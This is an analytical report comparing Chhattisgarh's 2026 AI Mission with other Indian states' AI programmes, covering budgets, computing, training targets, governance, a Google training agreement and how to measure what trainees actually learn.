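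Uttar Pradesh has also set separate targets for different levels of training. It wants to make 500,000 young people comfortable using AI, certify 100,000 technical students and produce 50,000 specialists. The Chhattisgarh cabinet's targets distinguish between students and government employees but don't specify how much either group should learn. Chhattisgarh could therefore meet its targets by offering only beginners' courses, whereas Uttar Pradesh would miss two of its own.

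The other states plan to spend more on computing. Maharashtra plans a shared facility with 2,000 GPUs, Haryana an advanced computing facility, and Madhya Pradesh its own GPU clusters. Uttar Pradesh will include GPU capacity in its "UP AI Stack", a platform where departments can also share data and build tools.

At the subsidised national rate, running 2,000 GPUs continuously would cost about ₹114 crore a year, more than Chhattisgarh's yearly budget for the whole mission. Chhattisgarh seems right to leave this out, because the national pool appears to have plenty of unused capacity. A state facility would make more sense for data that departments are unwilling to send elsewhere, but it would need far fewer than 2,000 GPUs.

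Uttar Pradesh's shared software platform is a better idea to copy. The state will choose one main contractor to design, build and run it, and will review the work against service standards and milestones, according to Naidunia's *योगी कैबिनेट का ऐतिहासिक फैसला* (2026). A shared platform should avoid the duplication that Chhattisgarh risks with separate departmental roadmaps, but Uttar Pradesh will depend heavily on one company, and replacing it later could be expensive.

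Uttar Pradesh's target for services is also more useful, because it allows for most pilots to stay small or fail. The state wants to develop or deploy more than 100 AI applications and then expand 25 to 30 of them. Chhattisgarh's target is to develop more than 50 services, with no second stage for expanding them.

### District centres or university centres

Madhya Pradesh plans to put Centres of Excellence, industry-sponsored labs and doctoral fellowships in universities, and to open startup accelerators in Bhopal and Indore, its two largest cities. Universities already have teachers, students and equipment, but a farmers' cooperative or a small workshop 200 kilometres away will get little from them.

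Uttar Pradesh's district centres are meant to deal with local problems and offer training and startup support near people's homes. They may be thinly staffed, since each district will get one AI fellow for one year, on ₹40,000 a month. All 75 fellows would cost ₹3.6 crore a year. A fellow can run workshops and help an office choose software, but will probably leave just as they have learned how the district works.

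Chhattisgarh's AI Mission is closer to the university model. The state's 33 district centres belong to the Startup and NIPUN Mission. Putting an AI fellow in each centre on Uttar Pradesh's terms would cost about ₹1.6 crore a year, which is under 2% of the AI Mission's yearly budget. Two-year contracts would also be affordable.

### Incentives for companies

Maharashtra relies most on incentives. According to The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment*, companies can get a capital subsidy of up to 20%, a full exemption from stamp duty (a tax on property deals and other documents), cheaper electricity, and refunds of patent and certification costs. The capital subsidy seems to be for small and medium-sized firms. The land and power concessions are worth most to large companies, because a data centre buys far more land and electricity than a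 small software firm does.

Uttar Pradesh tries to attract large investors through a separate data centre policy. *Beyond IT parks* (Sharma, 2026), an admiring opinion piece, credits the 2021 version with nearly ₹21,000 crore of investment and 644 megawatts of "committed" capacity. The 2026 version aims for another 2,000 megawatts and more than ₹4.9 lakh crore (₹4.9 trillion) of private investment. That would be over seven times as much investment per megawatt, perhaps because the new figure includes AI chips. Committed capacity is what companies have promised to build, and construction can take a long time, as it has at RackBank's park in Nava Raipur.

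Madhya Pradesh's list has more for small firms, including seed grants, shared labs and money for new technology. Chhattisgarh's mission is also aimed at small firms. Its target of 300 startups is three times that of Uttar Pradesh, which has about eight times as many people. Chhattisgarh's target looks high for a state that had 75 AI startups last year, though Uttar Pradesh's also looks low for its size.

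### Rules and the bodies in charge

Madhya Pradesh has made the strongest promise on safe use. According to Asianet Newsable, the state will require all AI systems to meet strict standards of transparency, auditability and privacy, and AI will always work under human oversight. But the promise comes from a press release, which can't bind a department, and the state does not appear to have published the standards. For now, the promise is about as binding as Chhattisgarh's plan for an AI policy.

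Uttar Pradesh's planned framework is more specific than Chhattisgarh's reported plan. It focuses on "high-impact" government systems and so separates uses by risk, which Chhattisgarh's plan does not do. It covers security, privacy, risk assessment, human oversight, and a check before a system goes into use. Such a check might have prevented wrongful denials like those in Telangana and Haryana.

Neighbouring Odisha is further along on paper. In March 2026 it issued operational guidelines for its AI policy, as Kawale notes. They set up a task force to decide strategy and an AI cell, inside the state's existing computer agency, to do the work, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Odisha government issues operational guidelines for AI policy implementation*. (Odisha is missing from the table because it does not seem to have announced an outlay.)

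Haryana and Uttar Pradesh are instead creating separate bodies. Uttar Pradesh's will be a registered society with its own chief executive, supervised by three tiers of committees. A registered society can usually hire specialists on better terms than a government department can, but it takes time to set up. Chhattisgarh already has such a society, CHiPS, so it could have the same flexibility without building a new organisation.

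### What the earlier programmes have delivered

Telangana announced an AI mission in 2020, with subsidised computing and an "AI city" near Hyderabad, according to Vision IAS's *Mini ‘AI Missions’ Sprout in States Boosting Adoption and Innovation* (2025). The state does not seem to have published a comparison of its results with its original promises, although after six years its mission ought to be the best guide to how these programmes turn out. Tamil Nadu and Kerala do not seem to have published such comparisons either for their much smaller efforts, Tamil Nadu's ₹14 crore for AI in 2024-25 and Kerala's ₹10 crore GPU cluster.

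Haryana therefore offers the clearest record, and it is a slow one. In April 2026, 11 months after the cabinet's approval, the chief minister reviewed progress. Rediff's *Haryana's AI Programme Gains Momentum with World Bank Collaboration* (2026) gives the position at that point:

| Promised | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Project running from 2025 to 2028 | Central government had approved a preliminary report in January; detailed report due in June |
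| Hubs in Gurugram and Panchkula | Both still planned |
| Over 100,000 people trained | No number reported |
| Over 100 startups incubated | No number reported |
| AI tools for departments | Departments had 15 days to suggest uses |

One of the project's three financial years had already ended. The Tribune's *Rs 474-cr AI Mission to future-proof Haryana workforce* reported that the previous month's budget nonetheless included a "dedicated allocation" of ₹474 crore for Haryana's AI mission. The cabinet had approved the same sum in 2025.

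Part of the delay came from the World Bank's involvement, because the proposal had to pass the national IT ministry, NITI Aayog and the finance ministry's Department of Economic Affairs. Chhattisgarh is using its own money, so it can skip those reviews. It still has to ask its departments what they want AI for, which Haryana did only after 11 months. Haryana will at least test tools in a World Bank-funded "sandbox" before investing in them, and must justify its costs in a detailed report.

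Uttar Pradesh's earlier work had produced some results before its cabinet approved its own mission. Its first three national data labs, which Angel One places in Lucknow, Gorakhpur and Pilibhit, were under 5% of the number planned, though the rollout was at an early stage. The same share of Chhattisgarh's 100 planned labs would be about five.

Training has moved faster. By August 2026, 50,000 students had taken the test for Uttar Pradesh's "AI for All" course, with an average score of 70.41, according to Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course sees 50,000 students* (2026). That is a tenth of Chhattisgarh's training target. Without an initial test, the score doesn't measure how much the students learned, but it is more informative than a count of certificates.

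Maharashtra's programme is too new to judge. A month after the approval, Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis said the state was still setting up the service that would offer its 2,000 GPUs, News On AIR reported.

If Chhattisgarh follows the same pattern, it will report large training numbers within a year or so, while most of its labs and centres still lack sites, equipment or staff. Early training figures would then be a poor measure of progress on the rest of the mission.

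## The steering committee and the training of students and officials, November 2026

The AI Mission's steering committee met for the first time in November 2026, about 14 weeks after the cabinet approved the programme. Chief Secretary Vikassheel, the state's most senior civil servant, chaired the meeting at Mahanadi Bhavan in Nava Raipur. The committee probably met on 10 November or shortly before, because Apna Chhattisgarh reported the meeting on the morning of 11 November with a photograph whose file name contains the previous day's date.

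### What the committee decided

According to the report, the state will open the five Centres of Excellence in Raipur and other administrative divisions and train 1.5 lakh (150,000) government employees. Only the point about the centres is new, since the cabinet had already set the training target in August. The committee may have decided more, but no opening date, host institution or release of funds appears to be public.

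The funds are the most urgent of these, because any unspent money voted for 2026-27 lapses on 31 March, less than five months after the meeting. The IT department could still buy computers and online courses in that time. A Centre of Excellence needs a host, a building and staff, so it is unlikely to spend much before April.

The mission needs a committee at this level because the IT department can't require a school or college to teach AI. Schools, colleges and vocational institutes come under three other departments, and the chief secretary can settle disputes between them.

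Vikassheel, the chief secretary, also chairs other committees, including the similarly named "State Steering Committee" for PM-SETU, a national scheme to upgrade vocational institutes. At a meeting on 1 December, it discussed five-year investment plans for groups of institutes in Bastar and Durg, Apna Chhattisgarh reported. The AI Mission also plans labs in vocational institutes, so the two committees could easily duplicate each other's equipment.

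### Where the centres will go

Chhattisgarh has five divisions: Raipur, Durg, Bilaspur, Surguja and Bastar. The announcement most naturally means one centre in each, though it does not rule out two in Raipur. The July plan put the centres in universities. Each division has a state university, so the government could put a university centre in every division without founding a new institution.

Splitting the centres evenly among the divisions would favour the two most remote, Surguja in the north and Bastar in the south, which had about 27% of the state's people at the 2011 census and would get 40% of the centres. Jagdalpur, Bastar's main town, is roughly 300 kilometres by road from Raipur, so students there would get little use from a centre in the capital.

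Staffing will be harder. Raipur has a National Institute of Technology and Durg division has an Indian Institute of Technology, but Jagdalpur and Ambikapur, the main town in Surguja, have nothing comparable. If a centre costs ₹20 crore, as in Delhi and Kerala, it will have about ₹4 crore a year for all its expenses, and few specialists will move there on that budget. A Bastar centre might do better with a narrow subject suited to its location, such as collecting speech recordings in Gondi and Halbi.

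It has also become hard to tell from the name "centre of excellence" who is paying. At a review on 26 November, Chief Minister Sai said the state would turn 30 colleges into centres of excellence for teaching and research, with modern laboratories, libraries and smart classrooms. Kumar (2026) reports in the Hindi newspaper Naidunia a proposal to spend ₹10 crore per college over two years. The total would be ₹300 crore, equal to 60% of the AI Mission's five-year outlay. The 2026-27 budget has ₹50 crore for the higher education mission, so most of the money would have to come later.

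Those 30 colleges are separate from the AI Mission's five centres, and the seven centres at NIT Raipur seem to be too. A new centre of excellence in Chhattisgarh is therefore little evidence of the AI Mission's progress unless the mission is paying for it.

### What each group would learn

The July plan, as Patrika reported it, offers different things to different groups.

**Schools** can reach whole classes cheaply with the planned awareness sessions. The robotics clubs and hackathons (contests where teams build something in a day or two) would teach more, but they mostly attract pupils who are already interested, and the clubs need equipment and a teacher who can run them. Unless the state sets a minimum course length, it could count a pupil who attended a one-hour talk as trained.

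Colleges would offer certificates and project grants. The grants are probably the most useful item in the plan, because students have to make something work. But only 24.5% of young people in the state are in higher education, compared with 30% nationally, so college courses would miss about three-quarters of the age group.

Vocational institutes would get AI labs. Their students mostly train for trades such as electrical work or fitting, and a general course on data labelling might not help them much. A lesson on using sensor readings to find a failing motor would be closer to their work.

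The state has a target for training government employees, but no course for them has been reported. It is unclear which employees the state means, and a police officer, a nurse and a land records clerk would need quite different lessons.

The state does not appear to have published a syllabus, course length or test for any of the four groups. The college certificates suggest some kind of assessment, although many online courses give certificates for completion alone.

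Officials who handle residents' records will also have to learn the new data protection rules. The State Data Governance Committee first met on 27 November to discuss keeping government data secure, sharing it between departments and carrying out the DPDP Act, according to Apna Chhattisgarh. The Act's main duties start in May 2027. Even if the state had begun training employees in December at the average pace its target requires, it would have reached only about 13,000 by then. It would make sense to train the people who process benefit applications first.

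One existing scheme could give students much longer practice. Kumar also reports that the higher education department is preparing compulsory 60-hour internships, worth two course credits, for about 1.4 lakh undergraduates. The scheme is not an AI programme, but the internships are four times as long as the 15-hour national AI course, and students have a reason to finish them. If a tenth of the students spent their internship cleaning data or testing a department's AI pilot, about 14,000 would get some real experience.

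### The pace required

To train 7.5 lakh people in five years, the state must average 12,500 a month (10,000 students and 2,500 employees), or about 600 every working day. Four months of the five years had passed by early December. If courses start in April 2027, the state will have to train about 14,400 people a month.

How hard it is to deliver the training depends almost entirely on the length of the course. The figures in the table are based on classes of 30, five hours of teaching a day, 21 working days a month and the original pace of 12,500 people.

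| Course | Days in class | Full-time trainers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 20 |
| 15 hours | 3 | 60 |
| 60 hours | 12 | 240 |

The target is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, since a state of 31 million people should be able to find 60 trainers for a basic course. Finding 240 who could teach a longer one would be much harder, as the state is already trying to fill 1,295 posts in higher education. School and college terms would also concentrate the training in part of the year, so the state would need more trainers at busy times than the table shows.

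Online courses remove this limit, at the price of not knowing who is paying attention.

### The agreement with Google

Another department, higher education, started the largest AI course in the weeks after the committee met. On 23 November, it signed a memorandum of understanding with Google for Education, Google's schools and universities business. The opening workshop in Raipur was for more than 500 teachers and officials from 22 colleges in the district and more than 50 staff of the higher education directorate, according to Patrika's *Raipur* (2026). The department plans ten more in-person sessions for its staff, with online training where needed.

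The course is about using AI at work. Higher Education Minister Tank Ram Verma said teachers would be able to prepare study material in several languages, plan lessons, explain difficult subjects more simply and give students better feedback. Office staff would use AI to write letters, prepare documents and analyse information. Verma also warned that AI's answers are not always correct and said staff should check them before using them.

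The agreement seems to be separate from the AI Mission. The IT department did not sign it, and there is no sign that the mission is paying for it. The state could still count the participants toward its employee target, since teachers at government colleges are government employees, but the workshop's 550 or so people are under 0.4% of that target.

Google's work with schools could add far more to the count. The company has a separate letter of intent with Raipur's district administration for a campaign that is meant to spread across the state and give AI certificates to more than 2 lakh teachers. Indian Masterminds' *Chhattisgarh Launches “AI-Enabled Education Campaign” to Transform School Learning* reports that the campaign will begin with workshops for 200 teachers and that Google will give teachers free access to its platforms.

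Two lakh is more than the AI Mission's target for employees. If the state counted the certified teachers it employs, it could report most or all of that target met without training any clerks. Training teachers is sensible because each teaches many pupils, but it would not help the departments that are supposed to run more than 50 AI services.

Free training and software save the state money, and Google gains users who learn its products first. This exchange is reasonable when the tools are used for lesson planning, but for office work the state would be wise to teach skills that carry over to other companies' tools, because departments may later switch suppliers.

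### The fellowship and other programmes

The Chief Minister's IT Fellowship is much smaller and more intensive. According to The Hitavada, the state runs it with IIIT Naya Raipur, a technology university in Nava Raipur, and will train 50 Chhattisgarh residents in advanced technical skills while they gain experience in government departments. The state will choose the fellows under its reservation rules, which set aside places for Scheduled Tribes and other disadvantaged groups.

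The state had launched the fellowship by July, before the cabinet approved the AI Mission. Fifty fellows would be enough to place one in each of the 35 departments on the Seva Setu portal. A fellow who can test a supplier's chatbot before the department buys it might save more than the training cost. The main risk is that departments use fellows as general computer support, or that private companies hire them as soon as they finish.

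Several programmes now teach AI or related skills in the state, and their totals should not be added together:

| Programme | Who runs it | People | Link to the AI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mission courses | IT department, with others | 6 lakh students and 1.5 lakh employees planned | Part of it |
| Google college agreement | Higher education department | About 550 in the first workshop | None reported |
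| Google school campaign | Raipur district administration | 200 teachers first, over 2 lakh planned | None reported |
| IT Fellowship | State government and IIIT Naya Raipur | 50 | Began before the mission's approval |
| Startup and NIPUN Mission | Apparently the Industries Department | No number reported | Separate mission |

No lab, centre or course under the AI Mission's own name appears to have opened by early December.

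### Attendance and usable skill

India has already run a far larger course in basic digital skills, the Pradhan Mantri Gramin Digital Saksharta Abhiyan for rural households. In about 20 hours, it taught people to use a computer or phone, search the internet and make digital payments. According to central government figures, it had trained 6.39 crore people by the time it ended in March 2024, and about 4.78 crore of them, or 75%, had passed a test and received a certificate. At that rate, about 5.6 lakh of 7.5 lakh trainees in Chhattisgarh would earn certificates.

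The scheme paid its training partners for each person who passed, rather than for each person who attended. Chhattisgarh could copy this. But it gives trainers a reason to help people cheat, so someone other than the trainers has to run the test.

Online courses lose many more people. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed 565 runs of free online courses from Harvard and MIT, with 5.6 million learners between 2012 and 2018. About half of those who registered never opened the course. In the last year of the data, 3% of participants finished, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Officials whose managers expect them to finish, and students who need the credit, should do better than volunteers, but the number of people registered for an online AI course would still be a nearly worthless measure of training.

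Finishing a course doesn't guarantee that someone can use AI well. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. On one task, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction.

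So the short training did not help people notice the mistake, and it may have made them trust the software more. On tasks that suited GPT-4, though, consultants who had received the training did slightly better than those with GPT-4 alone. The exact percentages won't carry over to district clerks using today's much stronger models. But an official checking a pension rule must also decide when to believe a fluent answer. Better models make fewer mistakes, which could make people less likely to look for them.

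Verma's advice to check AI's answers is right, but people probably need to practise it. A course for officials could give them ten draft replies to residents, three of which have the wrong income limit or omit a required document, and ask them to find the errors by checking the replies against the actual rules. A course for college students could ask them to build a small tool and then explain where it fails.

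The state could test only a sample of trainees this thoroughly. If it tested 400 chosen at random each month, about 3% of the 12,500 trained, it could estimate the share who passed to within about five percentage points. It should also test them before the course, because some will already know the material, and again three months later, when many will have forgotten it.
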